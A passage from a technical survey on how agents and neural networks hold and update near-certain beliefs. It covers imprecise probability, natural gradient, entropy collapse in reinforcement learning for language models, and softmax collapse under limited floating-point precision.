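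Much of the similarity comes from how the simulation was set up. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the credal set's range for heads was 0.2 to 0.984, and the range from Dempster's rule was 0.206 to 0.976. To get the second range, Radzvilas and colleagues turned the tosses into a belief function with the credal set's formulas. They then combined it with an initial state that left 98% of the agent's belief uncommitted, which changed it very little. The simulation therefore shows that using Dempster's rule in this way makes little difference to the result, but other ways of using it could make more. The agents also learned slowly because their priors counted as much as 100 imaginary tosses. Walley's model with *s* = 2 would have given a range from 0.889 to 0.963.

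Another option is to discard any function that gave too low a probability to what the agent then observed. This removes stubborn functions that predicted badly. Vallinder notes that the agent could end up with no functions, and that the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.08, and a function gives a probability of 0.05 to fact A, 0.5 to fact B, and 0.05 to both together. If the agent learns A first, it discards the function. If it learns B first, it keeps the function, which then gives A a probability of 0.1, so the agent still keeps it after learning A.

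### Choosing where to start

Bradley keeps conditioning but restricts the set of priors by limiting how many imaginary tosses each may count. This gives the same range of probabilities for the next toss as Walley's model with *s* equal to the limit, and the range narrows toward the coin's true chance. The limit removes only priors that respond too slowly to evidence, and keeps those that start near 0 or 1. Bradley compares the limit to an attitude to risk, since it expresses how much evidence an agent wants before committing itself, and thinks rationality shouldn't dictate a single value.

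Vallinder suggests more generally that agents may choose their initial sets within broad limits, so a cautious agent can start with a wider set. This is probably the most practical answer, but it gives up part of the original case for credal sets. Joyce objected that precise credences go beyond the evidence, and an initial set chosen this way also goes beyond it, though not as far.

Someone who wants to avoid any such choice could turn to Henry Kyburg's theory, which *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* recommends. In this theory, a probability is an objective measure of how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, and its value can be a range.

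Vallinder also considers giving each function in the set a weight that changes with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range might still be 0 to 1, but most of the weight could be on functions that give heads a probability close to 0.5. The agent would then store something much like a second-order distribution, and its designers would have to choose the initial weights.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia could also make an agent's beliefs depend on whether it became aware of a possibility before or after it got the relevant evidence. Suppose two agents watch the same 1,000 tosses. One considers the next toss from the start, begins with a vacuous credence, and stays stuck there. The other considers it only afterwards and forms a narrow range from the record. They have the same evidence, so it is hard to see why their beliefs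 should differ, and Xu finds this difficult to accept.

### Learning to act well without settled beliefs

An agent might not need precise beliefs if it can learn to make good choices. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have studied this in infra-Bayesianism, a theory they introduced in 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. When it updates, it keeps track of how well its policy would have done if the evidence had been different. This keeps its original plan optimal, which avoids the conflict between plan and belief in the witness example.

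Suppose the robot takes route A or route B every morning and earns 1 point if it arrives on time. One hypothesis is that A gives at least an 80% chance of arriving on time and B at least 60%. The other hypothesis swaps the two figures. Under either hypothesis, the chances can vary from day to day in any way but never fall below these minimums, so always taking the route with the higher minimum guarantees an average of at least 0.8 points a day. The robot's regret after N days is 0.8 × N minus its expected total score.

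The robot can start with A and keep using it as long as the results are compatible with a chance of at least 80%. If it arrives on time only 60 times in the first 100 days, it has good reason to switch to B. If it keeps arriving on time on 85% of days with A, it may never find out which hypothesis is true, but it is doing better than the guarantee. It loses out only while A is a poor route and bad luck on a good route could still explain the results. The effect of luck on the total number of on-time arrivals grows roughly with the square root of the number of days.

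Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for a broad class of repeated choices. Up to a logarithmic factor, regret grows no faster than:

constant × √N

Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The bound holds if the agent knows a class of hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, one of them is true, and the result of each choice comes from a distribution which that hypothesis allows. An adversary may choose this distribution separately in each round. The constant in the bound depends on the class. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to some problems in which actions also change the agent's situation, but doesn't address how to compute the choices efficiently.

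These results don't remove belief inertia. The regret bound compares the agent's reward with the reward the true hypothesis guarantees, and a vacuous hypothesis guarantees nothing. If the robot's only hypothesis were that each route's chance of arriving on time could be anything from 0 to 1, the guarantee would be 0 points a day, so any choice of routes would meet it.

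## How does the choice of scale affect learning by gradient descent?

Conditioning leads to the same beliefs whether an agent stores probabilities, odds or log-odds. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, and there the scale does make a difference. A network contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its designers choose a loss function that measures how bad its outputs are. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

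new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The designers also choose the learning rate.

Suppose the robot's network assigns "blocked" a probability *q* of 0.001 from a camera image, but the aisle is blocked. The loss is −ln *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For simplicity, let the network have a single parameter.

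If that parameter is *q*, the gradient is −1/*q*, or −1,000. With a learning rate of one millionth, a single step doubles *q* to 0.002. If the parameter is instead the log-odds of "blocked", which start at −6.9 in natural logarithms, the gradient is −0.999. A step with the same learning rate raises *q* by only a billionth, which is one millionth of the increase in the first case.

The slope that relates *q* to the log-odds is *q*(1 − *q*), which is about 0.001 here. It shrinks the gradient, and then shrinks the resulting change in *q* again, so a step in log-odds changes *q* about a million times less than a step in *q* at the same learning rate. A larger learning rate for log-odds would not make the two paths match, because this factor varies with *q* and is only 16 when *q* is 0.5. Smaller steps don't help either. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) notes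 that even the continuous version of gradient descent depends on how the model is parameterized.

### Correcting a confident error

Networks normally store logits, so how fast they correct a confident error depends on the training objective. The table compares expected reward with two losses. For expected reward, *q* is the probability of choosing the better of two actions, which earns 1 point while the other earns 0. The last column uses a learning rate of 1.

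| Training objective | Gradient on the logit | At *q* = 0.5 | At *q* = 0.001 | Steps from 0.001 to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cross-entropy, −ln *q* | *q* − 1 | −0.5 | −0.999 | 8 |
| Lower the squared error, (1 − *q*)² | −2*q*(1 − *q*)² | −0.25 | −0.002 | about 510 |
| Raise the expected reward, *q* | *q*(1 − *q*) | 0.25 | 0.001 | about 1,020 |

All three objectives raise the logit of the right answer, at similar speeds when starting from even odds. But when *q* is near 0, a change in the logit hardly changes *q*. Squared error and expected reward stay between 0 and 1, so they hardly change either. Cross-entropy grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, and its slope of −1/*q* cancels the small slope of *q*. A confidently wrong classifier trained with cross-entropy can therefore learn quickly, while a confidently wrong policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on expected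 reward learns slowly, even if both have the same logit.

Part of the policy's problem is a lack of experience. In practice, it has to try the actions to learn which is better, and at a *q* of 0.001 it tries the better one about once in 1,000 attempts. That success raises the logit by 0.999, an average of about 0.001 per attempt.

### The natural gradient

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's probabilities rather than the stored numbers. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) defines it as the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. With one parameter, this means dividing the gradient by the average squared slope of the log-probability of whichever action the agent takes.

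For a policy with two actions and one logit, that slope is 1 − *q* for the better action and −*q* for the other. Weighting the squares by the probabilities of the two actions gives:

Fisher information = *q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*)

The ordinary gradient of the expected reward is *q*(1 − *q*) times the difference in reward, and dividing it by the Fisher information leaves only that difference. The log-odds therefore rise at a constant speed, however small *q* is. With a learning rate of 1, the policy in the table would go from a probability of 0.001 to even odds in seven steps. With a learning rate of 2.3, each step would add 10 dB, as much as one "blocked" reading from the robot's sensor.

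Storing *q* directly gives the same path. The ordinary gradient is then the difference in reward. Dividing it by the Fisher information, 1 / (*q*(1 − *q*)), makes *q* rise at *q*(1 − *q*) times that difference, so the log-odds again change at a constant speed.

Martens points out that the match is exact only for very small steps. If *q* starts at 0.5, a step with a learning rate of 2.3 moves it to 0.909 if the agent stores log-odds, but to 1.075, which isn't a probability, if the agent stores *q* itself. The Fisher matrix is far too large to compute exactly for a big network, so engineers have to approximate it.

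The result extends to any number of actions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that under the natural gradient, each logit in a softmax rises at a rate equal to its action's reward. The probabilities then follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection:

rate of change of a probability = probability × (reward − average reward)

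*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows that Bayesian updating follows a version of the same equation, in which hypotheses compete and their fitness depends on how well they predict the data. If each hypothesis's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the evidence, one natural-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds these logarithms to the logits, which is exactly what conditioning does. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) accordingly treats log-odds as the natural coordinates for this equation.

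The natural gradient removes the effect of the scale, but it changes the log-odds at a constant speed only for some objectives. With cross-entropy, the speed is 1/*q*, so at a *q* of 0.001 and a learning rate of 1, a single step would add 1,000 to the log-odds.

The ordinary gradient can also change the relative probabilities of equally good actions. Suppose the robot chooses among three routes. Routes A and B always earn 1 point and route C earns nothing, and the robot initially chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the natural gradient, A stays twice as likely as B, just as conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses that predicted the evidence equally well. Under the ordinary gradient, A's logit rises faster than B's because A is already more likely. By the time the probability of C has fallen to 1%, A is about eight times as likely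 as B.

### Logits that never stop growing

Leaving aside rounding, a softmax with finite logits never gives an option a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but training can still move the logits towards infinity.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies classifiers that compute a logit as a weighted sum of their inputs. It assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such weights makes the classifier more confident in every correct answer, which lowers the cross-entropy, so no finite weights minimize it. The paper proves that after *t* steps of gradient descent, the weights have grown roughly in proportion to ln *t* and the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/*t*.

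For the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, the log-odds of the right answer after *t* steps grow roughly as ln *t*, so ten times as many steps add about 10 dB. The classifier gains this by going over the same data again. The robot would need another sensor reading to gain as much, because an agent that conditions on its data counts each example only once.

Soudry and colleagues also proved that the extra training slowly moves the boundary toward the one with the widest margin between the classes, which can improve accuracy on new examples. But the loss on new examples can rise at the same time, because the classifier becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes.

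A classifier can lose this confidence much faster than it gained it. With a single logit and a learning rate of 1, a million steps on the same label bring the log-odds to about 13.8, or 60 dB. If the label then changes, training on cross-entropy returns the log-odds to zero in about 15 steps. A policy trained on expected reward would need about a million steps to return to zero from the same log-odds.

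Designers can stop the log-odds from growing without limit by using label smoothing, which replaces the training target of 1 with a slightly lower number. For example, the targets might be 0.95 for the right answer and 0.05 for the wrong one. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) shows that the gradient of the cross-entropy on each logit is the network's probability minus the target. When the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, the gradient on that answer's logit is −0.949, so the network still corrects a confident error quickly. At 0.95 the gradient is zero, and at 0.999 it is +0.049, so training lowers the logit. The loss is therefore lowest at finite log-odds of 2.9, or 12.8 dB.

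The effect resembles OctoMap's clamping and has a similar drawback. A network that is right 99.9% of the time on some kind of image would learn to give a probability of 0.949 instead of 0.999. Designers who know how much smoothing they used can convert the number back, but the original values can't be recovered from a clamped map.

### Exact zeros with sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo designed sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give probabilities of exactly 0. It finds the probabilities closest to the scores in straight-line distance. To do this, it subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with 0, choosing the threshold so that the results sum to 1. With two options, a score difference of 1 is enough to give the higher-scoring option a probability of 1.

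| | Clear | Pallet | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Softmax probability | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Sparsemax probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A small change in the score for "pallet" doesn't change these sparsemax probabilities. If the designers train the network on a reward that depends only on the probabilities, the gradient on that score is zero, and the network can't learn to give "pallet" a nonzero probability again unless the other scores change. Cross-entropy doesn't work either, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

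Martins and Astudillo therefore built a separate loss whose gradient is again the probability minus the target. If the aisle contains a pallet, the gradient is +1 on "clear" and −1 on "pallet". One step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the scores to 1.5, 1 and 0, which raises the probability of "pallet" from 0 to 0.25. A credence of 0 is permanent under conditioning, but the network can revise a probability of 0 because it still stores a finite score for "pallet". The loss also reaches its minimum once the right answer's score leads by 1, so training doesn't keep increasing the scores.

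### How slowly a policy can learn

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies the slow learning of softmax policies in a simple setting. It assumes one logit for each action and an exact gradient, with no sampling noise. It proves that the policy always reaches the best action eventually, and that its shortfall in reward after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. It also proves that no faster rate is possible with ordinary steps of limited size.

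How long this takes depends heavily on the starting point. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy was close to optimal after 100 steps when the initial probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. That action starts out five times as likely as the best one, so its logit rises faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, which leaves the best action with an advantage of only about 0.1. The best action also has a tiny probability by then, so its logit rises very slowly.

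Learning can be far slower in problems with many connected situations. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes cases where the number of steps grows exponentially, and attributes this to the best actions having probabilities close to 0. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that the natural gradient also reaches the best policy when the gradient is exact, but at a different rate. With two actions, for example, the natural gradient changes the log-odds at a constant speed, so the shortfall shrinks exponentially.

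Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus also gives exponentially fast convergence. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the action taken, so it is 0 if one action is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. The bonus rewards higher entropy, which keeps every probability away from 0. The policy converges to a compromise between reward and entropy, so it still chooses worse actions some of the time.

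### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers use similar updates to train language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a softmax gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to problems such as maths questions. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely.

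In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They did nothing to preserve entropy. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

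They traced the collapse to the update rule. With one independent logit per token, each logit changes by:

learning rate × probability × advantage

A token's advantage is how much better than average the results are when that token is chosen. Entropy falls when tokens that were already likely have a high advantage, and rises when rare tokens do. In the experiments, the first effect was stronger throughout training, as it was for route A.

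The softmax scale only partly explains why entropy falls. Cui and colleagues derive a similar formula for the natural gradient, under which entropy also falls if the likelier tokens are better. The objective contributes too, because keeping alternatives to an answer that works doesn't raise expected reward. The scale affects which good answers remain likely and how hard it is to make a rare one likely again.

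Cui and colleagues also found that a simple formula predicted a model's performance from its entropy, which suggested that models improve by losing entropy and stop improving when it runs out. They noted that other training set-ups had shown different patterns. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, then found that this loss isn't necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its initial level. The model's accuracy on a maths competition kept rising and overtook that of the same model trained without the bonus.

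*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) confirms the collapse. The entropy of the same model fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps. The paper's remedy is to strengthen the updates that raise entropy and weaken those that lower it until the two roughly cancel out.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model whose entropy has collapsed can still learn something new. They trained models on competition maths and then on operating apps, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. Models that lost most of their entropy in the first stage did much worse in the second than models trained with methods that preserve it. The researchers also found that rounding errors had caused some of the collapse.

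### A policy's probabilities are not beliefs

A policy's probabilities describe how often an agent takes each action. They can be close to 0 or 1 when the agent is unsure about the world, and far from both when it is sure. For example, if a collision would be harmful enough, a robot should take a detour even when it is 99% sure that the aisle is clear. Training on expected reward would move the probability of a detour towards 1, but this wouldn't mean that the robot had become certain that the aisle was blocked.

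The same network output can be a belief or a policy, depending on how the designers train the network. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the network outputs a probability *q* for heads. If the designers train it to predict the tosses with cross-entropy, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the logit for heads is *q* − 0.6, so *q* settles at 0.6. If they instead have it guess heads with probability *q* and give it 1 point for each correct guess, the average gradient of the reward is 0.2 × *q*(1 − *q*). This is always positive, so *q* keeps rising towards 1, because always guessing heads earns the most points.

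Even with an entropy bonus, the policy isn't a belief about the coin. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy, the best probability of guessing heads is 0.88. This number depends only on the rewards and the size of the bonus, so it would be the same whether the agent had learned about the coin from ten tosses or from 10,000. Mei and colleagues similarly note that the exploration an entropy bonus encourages doesn't depend on how much the agent knows.

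Jin and colleagues measured how well language models' probabilities for whole answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities per token than its incorrect ones. Afterwards, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The effect was stronger when the researchers deliberately sped up the collapse, and weaker when they used an entropy bonus.

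## What happens to near-certainty at finite numerical precision?

In exact arithmetic, a finite number of ordinary sensor readings can't make the robot certain, and a softmax with finite logits never gives a probability of exactly 1. But computers store only a limited number of digits, so rounding can make an agent exactly certain.

### Fine near 0, coarse near 1

Most programs store numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets its size. The common 32-bit format, fp32, has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The number 0.000000001 takes only one significant decimal digit, because it can be written as 1 × 10^−9, but 0.999999999 takes nine, so fp32 rounds it to 1.

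fp32 can store probabilities as small as 10^−38 at full precision, but the largest number it can store below 1 is about 0.99999994. Anything within about 3 × 10^−8 of 1 rounds to exactly 1.

Suppose the warehouse robot stores its credence in "clear" in fp32, starting at 0.999, and conditions on each reading. After four "clear" readings, the probability that the aisle is blocked is about 1.5 × 10^−7, so the stored credence is still slightly below 1. A fifth lowers that probability to 1.6 × 10^−8, and the stored credence rounds to 1. If a pallet then falls into the aisle, no number of "blocked" readings will lower the stored credence.

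If the robot instead stored its credence in "blocked", that number would round to 0 after about 44 "clear" readings, and the robot would be just as stuck. If it stores log-odds, five "clear" readings take the stored number from 30 to 78 dB, which is well within what fp32 can represent. The format stores −78 as precisely as 78, so log-odds work equally well for near-certainty in "blocked" and in "clear". Only above about 270 million dB does rounding stop a further 9.6 dB from changing the stored number.

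Developers often train language models in a shorter format, bf16. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, explain that bf16 covers the same range of sizes as fp32 but with fewer digits. Its numbers have only eight binary digits of precision, so the largest one below 1 is about 0.996. If a robot stored its initial credence of 0.999 in bf16, the credence would round to 1, making the robot certain before its first reading.

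### Softmax collapse

Neural networks also have this problem, even though they store logits, because training converts the logits to probabilities to calculate the loss, and the rounding happens in that step.

Converting logits to probabilities uses exponentials, which become too large for fp32 if a logit exceeds about 88. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) shows that a direct calculation with logits of 10, 100 and 1,000 returns "not a number" for the last two probabilities. In the same paper, a network trained with this calculation to recognise handwritten digits gave one digit a probability of exactly 1 and another exactly 0. The next training step divided 0 by 0, and the resulting "not a number" spread through the network until it stopped learning.

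Software libraries avoid this overflow by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. A second problem remains, which Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*.

Let the margin *m* be the log-odds of the right answer, in natural logarithms. If the right answer has the largest logit, its exponential after the subtraction is e^0, or 1, and the exponentials of the other answers add up to e^(−m). The probability of the right answer is therefore:

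q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient on the right answer's logit is q − 1. Training keeps increasing the margin m, and eventually e^(−m) is so small that 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1. The loss is then ln 1 = 0, and the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0.

Rounding doesn't erase the gradients on the wrong answers, because each gradient equals that answer's probability, and the program can store that small number without adding it to 1.

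Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is right. If the answers are the robot's three possibilities, the results are:

| | Exact value | Standard fp32 calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.05 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| Gradient on "clear" (logit 9) | −3.05 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| Gradient on "pallet" (logit −9) | 1.52 × 10^−8 | 1.52 × 10^−8 |
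| Gradient on "spill" (logit −9) | 1.52 × 10^−8 | 1.52 × 10^−8 |

The exact gradients sum to zero, so a step of gradient descent raises the correct answer's logit by as much as it lowers the other two combined. After the collapse, the step still lowers the wrong answers' logits but no longer raises the correct answer's.

The margin here is 17.3, just past the point where fp32 fails. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, shows that a format with *b* binary digits fails when the margin exceeds *b* × ln 2:

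| Format | Binary digits | Margin at collapse | In decibels | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 24 dB | 0.996 |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 72 dB | 0.99999994 |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 160 dB | 1 − 10^−16 |

The fp32 threshold is a little lower than the 75 dB at which the robot's stored credence rounds to 1, because fp32 numbers are spaced twice as far apart just above 1 as just below it.

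### Does collapse stop a network from generalizing?

Prieto and colleagues found that losing a gradient as small as 10^−8 can stop a network from learning a general rule. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right.

Prieto and colleagues' main task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. They trained a small network on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They didn't use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The network memorized the training pairs but made no progress on the others.

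With more training pairs, the network began to generalize and then stopped when a large share of the examples had collapsed. It stopped later with an fp64 softmax and earlier with a 16-bit one. With 40% of the pairs, even fp64 wasn't enough.

To test whether the missing gradient was the cause, the researchers took a network that would otherwise have generalized and removed the gradient on the right answers from epoch 6,000 onwards. The network stopped improving, which supports their explanation. However, the intervention was crude because it multiplied the right answers' logits by zero, which also changes the gradients on the wrong answers.

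They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly. It maps a logit *x* to *x* + 1 if *x* ≥ 0, and to 1 / (1 − *x*) otherwise. Suppose the right answer has a logit of *a* and a single wrong answer has −*a*. The odds of the right answer are then (*a* + 1)², so *a* has to reach about 4,095 before fp32 fails, compared with 8.3 under softmax. With StableMax, the network generalized after training on 40% of the pairs without weight decay.

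The researchers' other remedy was ⊥Grad, a modified optimizer which removes the part of the gradient that only scales up the weights. Scaling them up would make the network more confident without changing its answers. Networks trained with ⊥Grad generalized without a long period of memorization first. In a subtraction experiment, one network reached 100% accuracy on the test pairs within 400 steps.

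Neither method was a general improvement on softmax. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, accuracy was 69.3% with the usual softmax and optimizer, 65.9% with StableMax and 69.0% with ⊥Grad. StableMax also did much worse at predicting text. ⊥Grad improved accuracy on a smaller image dataset, from 60.0% to 62.7%.

### An exact repair

Barron and colleagues fix the calculation without changing the softmax function. The standard gradient on the right answer can be rewritten as:

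1 / (1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic. On the left, the program gets a tiny number by subtracting 1 from something very close to 1. On the right, the tiny number is in the numerator, so it is not lost even if the denominator rounds to 1. For the loss, the repaired program uses a library function that calculates ln(1 + *x*) accurately when *x* is tiny. In effect, it tracks the probability of being wrong, as the robot does if it stores its credence in "blocked".

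Maaz found that the code, as first published, could return "not a number" when one logit was far above all the others, as happens when a language model hides later words from earlier ones. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and reported that their experiments had used a version without the bug.

Barron and colleagues also found a related problem, softmax cancellation, which occurs when one network (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). The gradient on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. When the two are nearly equal, the rounding error can be larger than the difference. In one experiment, the student started as an exact copy of the teacher, so it should not have changed, but in bf16 rounding errors drove it away from the teacher and made it less accurate. They solve this by calculating the gradient from the differences between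 the logits, taken before the conversion to probabilities.

### Sudden spikes in the loss

*The Slingshot Mechanism* reports that networks repeatedly switch between stable and unstable phases late in training. The loss stays near zero for a while, then suddenly jumps.

Softmax collapse explains these spikes through its effect on Adam, a widely used optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. When all the examples have collapsed, the gradients are tiny, so the running average shrinks. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their gradients suddenly return. Adam divides them by an average that is still tiny, so it takes a very large step.

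Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, estimate that the returning gradient is about 40 times the previous average. In their experiments, typical changes to the final layer's weights rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004 in a single step, and the network's accuracy fell back almost to chance. The spikes disappeared when they calculated the loss in fp64 and left the rest of the network in fp32, and also when they forced the gradients to sum to zero.

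Barron and colleagues compared the standard calculation with their repair on small arithmetic tasks:

| Task and format | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* modulo 31, bf16, with weight decay | 93% | 100% |
| *a* + *b* modulo 31, fp32, with weight decay | 94% | 100% |
| *a* + *b* modulo 31, fp64, with weight decay | 100% | 100% |
| *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, fp32, no weight decay | 61% before a spike, 23% after | 85% |

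The last comparison is the most dramatic, but it used an ε of 10^−16, far below the usual 10^−8. Spikes aren't always harmful, and in some networks without weight decay they coincide with improvements on new examples. Barron and colleagues suggest that in networks that rescale their internal signals before the output layer, each spike makes the weights larger, so later steps have less effect, as if the learning rate had been reduced.

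### A limit set by the optimizer

The repair lets the margin pass the rounding threshold, but with weight decay it still stops growing. As long as a gradient is much larger than ε, Adam takes a step of about the same size however small the gradient is. Once the gradient is smaller than ε, the steps shrink with it, and weight decay can balance them. The gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m), so this happens when:

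m ≈ ln(1/ε)

The constant ε is meant to prevent division by zero. With its usual value of 10^−8, the predicted margin was 18.4, or 80 dB, and the measured margin was 17.9. With an ε of 10^−16, both were 36.8, or 160 dB. The networks had the same training data, but the change in ε made the odds they gave the right answers differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

The formula also explains why the spikes are common in fp32 at the usual setting of ε. The margin would settle at 18.4, but the standard calculation fails at a margin of 16.6. If ε is at least 10^−7, the margin settles at 16.1 or lower and the spikes don't occur. Without weight decay, nothing balances Adam's steps, so the margin keeps growing.

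### Collapse in larger networks

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that can learn their training examples perfectly, often on tasks with a single exact rule. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Weight decay limits these margins, and networks usually train on small batches whose examples rarely all collapse at once. An image classifier that Liu and colleagues trained in batches of 256 had no spikes even after about half of its examples had collapsed.

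Liu and colleagues also found collapse in a language model with 110 million parameters. In each training step, about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. Many were highly predictable, such as "org" in "example.org". But calculating the loss in fp64 didn't keep the logits from growing. They averaged 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 in fp32. Liu and colleagues think the logits grew for a different reason: some words are much more common than others.

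Rounding can also disrupt training without making any prediction certain. Qiu and Yao studied a language model whose loss exploded after several thousand steps in bf16. The cause was in its attention mechanism, which uses a softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. When several tokens tied for the highest score, the program multiplied each of their values by exactly 1 before adding them. Many of these values were negative, and rounding tended to make their sums slightly too negative, so the errors accumulated over many steps instead of cancelling out. Training became stable when Qiu and Yao changed the calculation to keep these multipliers below 1.

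### Can a collapsed network still change its mind?

Softmax collapse removes the gradient that would make a network more confident in an answer it already gets right, but it doesn't prevent the network from learning that the answer is wrong.

Suppose the robot's network gives "clear", "pallet" and "spill" logits of 9, −9 and −9, and the designers then label the same image "pallet". The loss is 18, and the gradients are almost exactly +1 on "clear" and −1 on "pallet". If each logit is a separate parameter and the learning rate is 1, "pallet" overtakes "clear" on the tenth step. As with sparsemax, the network can recover because it still stores finite logits.

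A policy trained on expected reward has more trouble. Suppose the same three logits belong to actions, and only the second earns a reward. The exact gradients on the first two logits are about 1.5 × 10^−8 in size. With a learning rate of 1, updates this small don't change 9 or −9 in fp32, because neighbouring fp32 numbers near those values are about 10^−6 apart. Prieto and colleagues observed lost updates like these when training networks with plain gradient descent. Adam can avoid the problem by making the steps larger. A policy that learns by trial and error could also recover after trying the rewarded action, but it would try that action only about once in 66 million attempts.

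## How do language models represent and update uncertainty?

Suppose someone describes a warehouse to a language model and asks whether an aisle is clear. We can look for the model's uncertainty in three places. The softmax gives each possible next token a probability, such as 0.97 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no". The activations, long lists of numbers the model computes before the softmax, may encode how likely the aisle is to be clear. Finally, if the user asks how confident the model is, it might write "80%".

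These three can conflict. A next-token probability depends on wording as well as on facts. In an example from *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026), five versions of Llama-3.1-8B are given a passage about Diwali and asked what families make for the event. The probability that the answer begins with the token "special" is 0.938 in one version and 0.029 in another. The versions all give the answer "special holiday meals", but some start it with a capital letter.

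A language model also generates its stated confidence as text, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats that statement as a separate channel from the next-token probabilities. A model that writes "80%" may have given "90%" almost as high a probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a stated confidence can either report an estimate from another method or be the only estimate available. In the second case, nothing guarantees that it matches the activations or the token probabilities.

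### Log-odds in behaviour

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model's behaviour with the same log-odds arithmetic as the robot's. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. For each persona, they asked the model 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether it would say something typical of that persona, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona.

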